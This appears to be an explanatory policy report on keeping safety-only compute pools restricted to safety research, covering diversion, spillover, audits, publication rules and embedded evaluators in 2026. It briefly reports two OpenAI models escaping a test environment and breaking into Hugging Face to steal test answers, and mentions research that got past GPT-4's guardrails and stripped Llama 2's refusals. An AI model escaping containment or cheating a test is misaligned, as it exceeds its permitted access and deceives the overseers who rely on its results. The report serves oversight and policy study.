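# Keeping a safety-only compute pool restricted to safety research: access rules, audits and dual-use boundaries

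## What a safety-only compute pool is, and the three ways its restriction can fail

A safety-only compute pool is a stock of computing capacity, or compute, that people may use only for AI safety research, whoever owns the machines. Compute includes the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the hours for which those chips are available. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to find out whether they would. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems. Both run on the same chips, start from the same models and use many of the same methods, so the hardware alone can't separate them. The pool therefore needs rules that define which work is allowed, and someone to check that researchers follow them.

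People set up such pools because safety research has become expensive. The Center for AI Safety, an American charity, says it has a pool because useful work often needs the newest models, which many researchers outside industry can't afford to run. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says that some safety research needs large amounts of compute in advance to work out the science, while other safety measures, such as monitoring, need it as a model runs.

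### Four forms of the pool

The simplest safety-only compute pool is a cluster run by a charity. The Center for AI Safety lends 256 A100 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work) free of charge to researchers in machine-learning safety. A charity with no AI product to sell gains little if researchers use its cluster for other work, but it is harder for the charity to enforce the restriction because the users are outsiders whose daily work it does not direct.

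A company can also set aside a share of its own chips. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. A company that owns such a pool also uses its other chips to compete for customers, so every chip in the pool has an obvious commercial use.

The law could also require companies to reserve a share of their compute for safety. AI Futures Project suggests that frontier companies, which build the most capable models, use a minimum of perhaps 25% of their compute for published safety research or donate that share to outside safety nonprofits.

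The last form is an exemption for safety work while capabilities work stops. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a short stop of this kind in November 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before it uses that model for research aimed at developing the next ones. As worded, the stop applies only to that research, so safety research can continue. No particular machines are set aside in this form. The pool is whatever compute safety researchers use during the stop, and a researcher whose capabilities project has just halted has a strong reason to relabel it as safety work.

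### Floor and fence

Discussions of safety compute often confuse floors, which set how much compute safety research must get, with fences, which limit what people may do with that compute. OpenAI's 20% was a floor. The charity's cluster has a fence but no floor, since nothing obliges the charity to keep 256 chips running next year. The 14-day wait has no floor either, because a company could do no safety research at all during those two weeks without breaking any rule.

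This difference affects how an auditor checks compliance. An auditor with honest totals can tell whether a company missed a floor by adding them up. To find a breach of a fence, the auditor has to know what a particular job was for, which the totals don't show.

A minimum amount of compute for safety research still depends on restricting how that compute is used, because the hours count only if they went to safety. AI Futures Project points out that a regulator enforcing a legal minimum would have to tell safety research from capabilities research unless companies must publish the work, and it expects regulators to find this very difficult. The company knows far more about its own projects than the regulator does, and most research probably mixes the two.

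### How a shared cluster works

A cluster is a group of computers on a fast network, so that one job can use many chips at once. A new user gets an account, which ties a login to a person. An administrator then adds the account to a project, which has a name, a stated purpose and a budget of chip time. To run an experiment, the researcher writes a job request, a short file that specifies the project, the chips and time needed (say, eight GPUs for twelve hours), and the program to run.

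The request goes to a scheduler, the software that shares out the machines. The scheduler confirms that the account belongs to the project and that the budget has hours left, places the request in a queue, and starts the program when enough chips are free. The program loads the model's weights from shared storage into the chips' memory. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy of them and the software to run them has the model. When the program finishes, it writes measurements, charts, logs and sometimes a new set of weights back to storage.

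An ordinary scheduler's record therefore shows who ran a program, under which project, on how many chips and for how long, but not whether the program still matches the purpose entered on a form months earlier. The restriction can also fail after the program has run, because researchers can copy stored results out of the cluster and use them anywhere.

Administrators usually keep the budget in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so eight GPUs for twelve hours cost 96. The charity's 256 chips, running day and night for a year, supply about 2.2 million. The other common unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as the multiplication of two numbers. Totals in FLOP measure the size of a training run. A common approximation for language models is

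training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training. If real jobs reach 40% of that, the charity's whole cluster delivers about 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, enough to train GPT-3 three times over. That is a serious research facility, though a tiny one by the standards of the companies at the frontier.

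The choice of unit can matter a lot for a floor. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, does about three times as many operations an hour on paper. If a company gave safety researchers 20% of its GPU-hours, all on A100s, and used H100s for everything else, the researchers would get only about 7% of its operations. Neither unit helps much with a fence, because a thousand GPU-hours count the same whether they are spent studying why a model lies or making it a better programmer.

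### Diversion, spillover and displacement

A hypothetical project shows how the restriction can fail. Four researchers at an AI company work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and how that produces its behaviour. They want to find the pattern of internal activity that appears when the company's model states a guess as fact. If the pattern is reliable, the company could use it to build a monitor that warns users when this happens. The project receives 50,000 GPU-hours from the company's safety-only pool.

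In March one of the four, under pressure from a product team, submits a 10,000 GPU-hour job under the project's name that trains the model further on programming exercises. The account is valid, the project exists and the budget has room, so the scheduler starts the job. This is diversion, the use of the pool's hardware for work that its rules do not allow. It is the plainest of the failures, and it leaves traces inside the pool because the training program, the exercises and the new weights must all be stored there, at least for a while.

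Now suppose the team spends all 50,000 hours as it promised, finds its pattern and describes it in an internal report. A group training the company's next model reads the report and uses the pattern to remove training examples on which the old model was merely guessing. The next model turns out better at mathematics. This is spillover: permitted safety work in the pool yields results or tools that advance capabilities elsewhere. Research that can serve both safety and capabilities is called dual-use. Restricting the pool to safety work doesn't prevent spillover, because every job in the pool was legitimate and the gain appeared on other chips, perhaps a year later.

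The likely size of the spillover is disputed. When AI Futures Project projects the effects of its own scheme, it assumes that a 25% share of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as spending a further 5% on them directly. The scheme leaves only 5% for capabilities research, so spillover at that rate would double the effective effort. The group chose the spillover figure as an input to its projection and did not measure it.

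In a case of displacement, the same four researchers were already doing this work the year before the pool opened, using 50,000 GPU-hours a year from the company's general cluster. When the company opens the pool, it moves their project there and gives the freed 50,000 hours to the team training its next product. Every job in the pool is real safety research, and the company can truthfully announce a new safety pool. But the amount of safety research has not changed, while capabilities research has gained 50,000 hours. The four researchers may still be better off if the pool's rules stop a product launch from taking their chips. An auditor could not detect the move by inspecting the pool alone and would need figures for all the company's compute, including for the year before the pool opened.

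A company-wide floor on safety compute guards against displacement if it exceeds the share the company already gives to safety. A firm that gives 10% would have to add 15 percentage points to meet a 25% floor, but could meet a 5% floor by relabeling what it already gives. The risk looks smaller in the charity's case, because if its users could not otherwise have afforded the chips, as the Center for AI Safety says of many academics, they had little earlier work to move.

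### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026 this was mostly a question for charities and for the internal budgets of a few companies. It became a public question on 28 July 2026, when the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems help to design their successors and could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

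They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. But the letter followed a security breach that had made the worry concrete. Nolan recounts that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

The letter left open what the tools should be, and the people who signed it disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take but hoped they would stay limited in scope. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred the companies to design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better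 than panic.

Any version of pacing that holds back capabilities research leaves chips idle or frees them for other uses. AI Futures Project sees two main uses for them, which are running existing models for paying customers and doing safety research. The first is much easier to police. Under a full pause, the strictest version of the group's plan, companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. The group would like to allow safety research even then, if possible, but concedes that this would complicate the pause, because inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research and because genuine safety research can advance capabilities too.

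The Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation that assessed the letter in detail, put reallocation at the core of its definition of pacing. Government and industry would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would move compute and talent out of the riskiest research, partly into spreading the use of existing AI and partly into making further automation safer. The proposal is milder than a legally required share because it relies on incentives, allows capabilities to improve much faster than they do today, and leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go. In a later summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs.

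The proposal also extends safety work beyond research on the models themselves to include "societal resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand what new AI systems can do. Fist and Khan give the example of using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. This is clearly useful, but a team that trained a model to find such weaknesses would also have improved a skill that attackers want. A pool open to resilience work would need a rule for that case.

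Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that spending an extra year or two on this could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would achieve much less if the freed compute drifted back into capabilities research. Anthropic has since taken on a small version of this problem. CNA reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's safeguards.

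People disagree about how to restrict a compute pool to safety work, and their proposals fall into three groups. Some would have reviewers judge each project's purpose, approving it before it starts and auditing it afterwards. Others would require researchers to publish the pool's code and results, with few exceptions, so that a company that used the pool for capabilities research would pay for the work and share the gains with its competitors. A third group would limit only what an inspector can count or check against a list, such as the size of a training run, instead of judging purpose.

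## The case for judging each project's purpose: approval before, audit after

People who know machine learning can usually tell what a project is for. A team that wants to know why a model lies and a team that wants it to win programming contests may book the same chips, but they write different proposals, collect different data and count different results as success. A reviewer who reads all this has far more evidence of purpose than an inspector who sees only chip-hours. Reviewers can refuse borderline projects or attach conditions to them. They can make some mistakes and the restriction will still work, provided most of the hours go to safety and anyone tempted to divert the rest runs a real risk of discovery.

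Judging purpose also lets a company keep its work private. AI Futures Project, which leans towards compulsory publication, concedes that a company forced to publish might keep its production code and newest algorithms out of its safety experiments to stop them from leaking. The experiments would then be less relevant to the models the company builds. A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can look at the production code.

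### A project on the charity's cluster

The Center for AI Safety's cluster works on this principle. As of September 2025, the charity took new outside applicants only if they already held an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Suppose the four interpretability researchers from the earlier example, who want to find the internal pattern that appears when a model states a guess as fact, work at a university and apply for time on the cluster's 256 chips. Schmidt Sciences would have judged their work before the charity's staff saw it.

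The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a charity, admits projects to its compute cluster only after its staff approve them. The lead researcher describes the project on a form and says how long it will take. After approval, the lead may add up to four collaborators and needs permission for any more. This limits the number of people staff must trust, although the lead chooses the first four.

The team then gets unlimited GPU-hours, which is unusual for a shared cluster. Because there is no quota, nobody will notice if the team uses too much. Instead, the scheduler limits the team in two ways. It gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs, and it stops every job after 48 hours unless staff have agreed to a longer run. Even a job that got all 256 GPUs for 48 hours would use 12,288 GPU-hours. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that is about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used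 to train GPT-3.

The 48-hour limit on jobs does not cap how long a team can train a model, because a program can save its weights every few hours and the next job can continue from the saved copy. The limit probably has more to do with sharing the machines fairly. But a team that wants a longer uninterrupted run has to ask a staff member, who can then ask what the run is for.

Staff check on projects three times a year, around early February, June and October, just after the submission deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. A team can ask for access until the next of these dates or the one after, which is four or eight months. At each date, the team's lead must send an update to keep the account open. A team that wants an extension applies again, and staff consider both the new proposal and what the team has produced on the cluster. If staff find someone using the cluster for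 work outside the approved directions, they suspend that person temporarily or permanently.

The obvious objection is that the team writes both the proposal and the updates, and knows far more about the work than the staff do. The rules don't provide for anyone to read the code. A project could also drift for months between updates, perhaps without anyone on the team intending it. For example, the researchers might look for the pattern in March, train the model to avoid it in April, and be working toward a better score by May.

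The charity has some protection against this. It loses nothing by turning down a doubtful proposal, and it doesn't have to prove to a court that the project was capabilities research. Its users mostly want to publish, and a paper about programming scores would be an odd result from a project on honesty. They will also want to use the cluster again next year. None of this would stop a determined cheat, but an academic team gains little from diverting compute. A company has more to gain and can keep its results to itself.

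### Safety that comes only from a better model

The rules exclude capabilities research and "work that improves safety as a consequence of improving general capabilities". CAIS's examples of general capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and the ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments.

The quoted clause closes a large loophole. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, which often means less harm. A model that knows more medicine, for example, gives safer medical advice. If that were enough, nearly every capabilities project could qualify for a safety pool. Under the exclusion, applicants must name a benefit that would remain if the model's general ability stayed the same.

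The four researchers' monitor passes this test because it shows users which answers to distrust, while the model answers as many questions correctly as before. If the team instead taught the model more facts to reduce guessing, the project would fail the test. Users would also see fewer false statements, but only because the model would answer more questions correctly.

A third version, in which the team trains the model to say "I don't know" whenever the pattern appears, is harder to classify. The model's score will fall on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers, because it no longer gets points from lucky guesses, but may rise on a test that deducts marks for errors. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether this project improves general capabilities merely because they have different tests in mind.

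The word "typical" also matters, because it means that work on adversarial robustness can count as safety. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave well when someone designs an input to make it fail. It is a kind of accuracy, but on atypical inputs, and it is among the topics CAIS most wants to support.

Read literally, the rule is stricter than a test of purpose. It excludes any work that improves general capabilities, even if the improvement is a small side effect of work with a large safety benefit. It also depends on the work's actual effects, which nobody knows when the proposal arrives, so staff have to judge the likely effects.

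The Center for AI Safety's list of results suggests that staff read the rule generously. Many of the projects are easy to classify as safety research. One team found an automatic way past GPT-4's guardrails. Another built a lie detector that works by asking a model unrelated follow-up questions. A third showed that a few hundred dollars of further training can remove nearly all refusals from Meta's Llama 2. But the list also includes a finding that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. This is a general weakness in how language models learn, and fixing it could make them more capable. Another project produced a large collection of flawed source code for training models to detect security holes, a skill that attackers also want. A reviewer can defend approving both projects, since finding a weakness is different from repairing it, but someone who knew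 only the text of the rule might have turned them down.

### Restrictions on public clusters

Publicly funded science routinely restricts shared computers by purpose. ACCESS (2025), the programme through which researchers in the United States apply for time on a national network of research computers, allows only work that fits the goals in the approved request. It awards time for open research that users intend to publish, and for education and training. Nobody may use the computers for financial gain. The lead researcher vouches for every member of the project and must remove people who leave. Every user accepts the terms again each year. ACCESS, the lead researcher and the centre that runs the machine can each suspend a user. TACC, the supercomputing centre of the University of Texas at Austin, has the same basic rule and also explicitly bans cryptocurrency mining.

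These terms are close to the charity's, and they show that large research facilities can run on approval, a responsible lead researcher and the threat of suspension. But their administrators have an easier task, because they only have to compare a job with its proposal, and a proposal to simulate hurricanes plainly doesn't cover mining cryptocurrency. Reviewers of a safety pool also have to ask whether the work will later help somebody do something else, since a job can match its proposal and still produce spillover.

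Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, restricts its cluster to its own scientific mission, so its position is closer to the charity's. A committee decides on outside collaborators and on projects that need many reserved GPUs. Faculty members report each year on the projects they ran, with links to the papers, code and data. Students lose their access if they run jobs for other people to get around the limits. The institute also requires users to release their results openly, which gives outsiders a chance to notice work outside the mission. But that mission covers research on intelligence in general, so the committee can approve a project that makes models more capable, and it never has to separate such projects from safety research, as a safety pool must.

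Governments have come close to creating public safety pools. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to offer researchers grants and cloud computing for work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The compute is tied to a specific grant, so the funder judges each project's purpose when choosing which to fund. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which began in January 2024, made safe and trustworthy AI an early priority but also serves many other fields.

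### Whether two reviewers would agree

The whole approach assumes that informed people would reach the same verdict on the same project, and there is a serious gap in the evidence for this. CAIS gives no figures on how often its staff agree with each other, and no well-known study has tested whether reviewers agree on what counts as AI safety research.

The nearest well-known evidence comes from an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 the organisers sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Those reviewers were ranking papers by quality for a limited number of places. Sorting proposals by subject should be easier, but the NeurIPS result is a reason not to take expert agreement for granted.

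A proper test would be cheap. Two reviewers could sort the same hundred proposals independently, and someone could then compare their decisions. The raw rate of agreement would flatter them, because most people who apply to a safety pool propose safety research, and two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by accident. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

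κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of the proposals. By chance alone, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.17 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So 85% is weaker agreement than it sounds. The borderline proposals would matter most, so a fair test should include plenty of them.

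### The precedent in biology

Biologists have a longer history of reviewing research that could do both good and harm. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved scrutiny beforehand, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread more easily. The government turned the idea into policy in 2012, requiring review of any project that used one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven listed effects. Reviewers then judged whether people could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm.

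This design limits how much anyone has to judge. A factual test, such as whether a laboratory works with Ebola virus, exempts most biology from the harder questions. A safety pool could likewise let routine work through and send reviewers only certain projects, such as those that train a model on programming or mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because the dangerous effects in biology are few and specific, while almost anything that teaches researchers how a model works might help them improve it.

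A careful system can also end up reviewing very little. In 2017 the US health department added a review for work "reasonably anticipated" to create or use more dangerous versions of possible pandemic pathogens. By early 2023 it had reviewed only three projects. The agencies that funded the research decided which projects to pass on, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Three may have been the right number, but an agency that wants its projects to go ahead is badly placed to decide which of them need further review. The same would be true of an AI company that chose which jobs to show a reviewer.

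American policy has since become less settled. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, and told his science office to replace the policy within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. More than twenty years after the committee listed its seven experiments, officials still disagreed about which research needed special oversight.

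### Auditors inside companies

A company's own pool needs more than an approval form, because managers can pressure whoever approves projects. AI Futures Project describes a way to enforce a safety compute floor without publication, using embedded auditors, who are outside examiners with almost as much access to a company's internal systems as an employee has. The auditors would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from that research in its best models. The regulator would then adjust the floor based on the size of those gains. The group still prefers publication but considers this scheme a serious alternative.

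For the first task, the auditors can check a random sample instead of reading everything. In the earlier example, a researcher diverted 10,000 of a project's 50,000 GPU-hours to training on programming exercises. If an auditor picks ten GPU-hours at random from the project's records and examines the job behind each, the chance that at least one belongs to the diverted job is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Small diversions are much harder to find. If the researcher had taken 1% of the hours, the auditor would need about 230 picks for a 90% chance. That seems an acceptable weakness, since large diversions do the most to advance capabilities. The auditor still has to recognise that the job was a diversion, which means reading the code and the training data and talking to the people involved.

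The second job addresses spillover, which inspecting job records cannot detect. Suppose a company follows AI Futures Project's suggested split of 70 units of compute for serving customers, 25 for safety and 5 for capabilities. Its safety team then finds a technique that achieves the same training result with 20% less compute. The 5 capabilities units now do the work of 6.25, a spillover of 1.25 units. The group's projection assumes 5 extra units, which would require the team's findings to halve the compute the company needs. A rough estimate like this would replace an argument about the researchers' intentions.

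Getting the 20% figure is the hard part. The surest method is to train two small models, one with the technique and one without, and compare them. But a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. The comparison is also capabilities research, because a company that sees the result learns whether the technique works. Auditors could keep the result from the company, or they could rely on expert guesses instead, which would be quicker but less reliable.

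A recent investigation suggests how rough the guesses might be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR put the pace at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Auditors with good access can apparently check totals well, but determining what caused an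 improvement is much harder, and tracing part of it to a single safety project would be harder still.

### What access evaluators had in 2026

Auditors can't approve projects or check them afterward from outside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing the model or using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was writing about dangerous models, but the point also applies to a compute pool, because you can't tell from a finished model which project's hours went into it.

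In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic has gone further so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, including customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

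Those are good terms for auditing a safety pool, with one exception. If safety researchers discovered a better way to design models, the details would be the kind of information Anthropic may remove. METR could report that spillover had occurred but might not be able to describe it.

The eleven-week study, which Anthropic had arranged separately and on looser terms, shows how much a company may want to remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, though they could share their main conclusions freely. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in comments that appear in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but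 said that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially damaging and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The concern about a roadmap is fair and would apply to any audit of spillover. Publishing the evidence would spread the insight that the rules were meant to contain, so the public would usually have to accept the auditor's verdict on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and says the access is not comparable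 to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The limits on conversation would hurt an auditor of a compute pool most. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the diversion example, the job request carried the safety project's name, so the best evidence would be in the messages between the researcher and the product team. Members of that team would be unlikely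 to be on a list of people approved to discuss safety.

Even what employees do tell Apollo may stay private. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let it publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. OpenAI told NPR, in the report the Boise station carried, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

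None of the programme's four assignments includes checking what OpenAI's safety researchers do with their compute. The assessors will examine how models behave and whether the company's monitoring works. Those questions are more urgent, but the audit that AI Futures Project proposes remains untried at OpenAI. The programme is only a few weeks old, and wider access may follow.

Even with full access, auditors may have too much to read. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often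 missed key details or was overconfident. An auditor of a large pool could sample jobs instead of reading them all, but would probably still need AI help to understand each one.

### Auditors who need the company's goodwill

Outside evaluators have publicly disagreed with a company. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

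METR's access depends on good relations with the companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. Companies could drop out without anyone announcing it, and METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes held back unflattering claims. An auditor of a compute pool would face the same pressure over borderline projects, which would be common. If the auditor gives the company the benefit of the doubt each time, the restriction will loosen even if no one lies.

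Money can make this worse. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. But unpaid evaluators still want to be invited back, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

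Auditors also depend on people inside the company who know where to look. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak has since accused the company of quietly retreating from its promise of employee-like access.

A law could deal with part of this by giving auditors a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw. AI Futures Project suggests that the auditors could be a government agency or government-certified private bodies, like the societies that inspect ships. But shipowners choose and pay those societies, so certification alone would not make auditors independent. Someone other than the company would also have to choose and pay them.

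## The case for publishing everything the pool produces

Auditors who depend on a company's goodwill and may have to keep their best evidence private are a weak check on it. An August 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project would let everyone else see the work too. The group credits the underlying idea to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. It doubts that a regulator can tell safety research from capabilities research, so auditors would have the simpler task of checking whether the company has published what it did. The group calls compute under this rule "transparent safety compute".

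Auditors would still need enough access to confirm the totals, but they would rarely have to decide what a project was for. Rivals, academics and journalists could read the code and see whether a company had filled its safety pool with programming exercises.

### From a 5% floor to a 25% floor

Under the group's proposal, companies would first have to spend perhaps 5% of their compute on published safety research or give that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The group wants this share low enough that the result would be tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities.

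By default, a company would have to publish the results and code of every job it ran on this compute. It could hold back some kinds of code agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities progress was published.

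Regulators would then adjust these rules until the pool seemed to produce safety progress without too much capabilities progress. After that they would raise the floor to perhaps 25%.

The four interpretability researchers from the earlier example would publish their pattern, the code that searches for it and their test results. They could withhold the code that loads the company's model. The colleague who diverted 10,000 GPU-hours would have to publish the training program and the scores it achieved. If the team left that job out, auditors could find the gap by comparing the publications with the scheduler's records, which takes much less skill than judging a job's purpose.

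Appeals still require some judgement, because an auditor has to recognise capabilities progress to insist on publishing it. But auditors only need to make that judgement when somebody wants to withhold something, and they can use the request to narrow their review. For example, if a company asks to remove forty lines from a ten-thousand-line program, the auditors know which forty to read.

The group does not specify whether new weights count as results. If they don't, the company could publish the training recipe and keep the improved coding model to itself, while rivals would have to pay for their own training run. Publishing the weights would remove that advantage, but it would also give the model to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

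Deciding when to raise the floor would also be difficult. The group suggests tracking capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. It would also like some of the tests to be private, so that companies can't prepare for them. A rise in the index wouldn't show whether the pool or the company's ordinary research had caused it. Safety progress has no equally established index, so regulators would have to rely on experts' opinions of the published work, though they could ask any expert they liked.

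### What a company gains from work it must publish

The group's main argument is that a company would have little reason to pay for capabilities research if it had to share the benefits with its rivals.

Suppose a company spends a million GPU-hours, worth $2 million, and finds a cheaper way to train models. The method saves it $1 million on its next model. If the company keeps the method secret, it also has a better product than its rivals for the six months they take to work out the method themselves, which earns it an extra $5 million in sales. The project makes a profit of $4 million. If the company has to publish and its rivals adopt the method at once, it doesn't get the extra sales, and the project loses $1 million.

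A legal floor weakens this argument. The company must spend those hours on published work, so it spends the $2 million whichever project it chooses. Its managers will compare the capabilities project with the safety research they could do instead. If the safety research would save the company $300,000 by preventing failures, the capabilities project still looks better, because it saves $1 million. Publication reduces the profit from capabilities research, but in this example not by enough to make safety research the more profitable choice.

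The gain to rivals may still deter the company. In the example, each rival also saves money on training and could use the savings to cut prices. A market leader has the most to lose from this, while a company that is behind may not mind. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published much of the method behind the models that made it famous in early 2025, and gained users and prestige. The deterrent therefore probably works best on market leaders, whose next models also worry regulators most. A company would also risk embarrassment, since the group expects publication to make egregious violations easy to notice.

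The historical evidence is mixed. Fist and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, data and training recipe in 2020. Two years later Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its compute, data and architecture. Both companies published by choice and continued doing capabilities research even though rivals could read the results. But developers became more secretive as more money was at stake. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the architecture and training details, citing competition as well as safety. Companies would hardly have given up the prestige of publishing unless they thought it was hurting them, which supports the group's argument.

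### When the discoverer keeps the advantage

The example assumed that rivals could use the method immediately. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of a more ambitious plan, which would make nearly all AI research public, objected that this kind of reasoning neglects first-mover advantage. If the company gets a head start of three months instead of six, it keeps $2.5 million of the extra sales and makes a $1.5 million profit, even though it has published everything. It breaks even with a head start of about five weeks. Rivals could easily take longer than that to test a method and train a large model with it. The group sets no deadline for publication, and every week between the experiment and the paper would add to the head start.

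Some discoveries may also be hard to copy because they depend on a huge collection of training tasks, or on software written for one company's chips. If the tasks or software are outside the pool, the company can publish everything the rule requires and still be the only one able to use the result for a long time.

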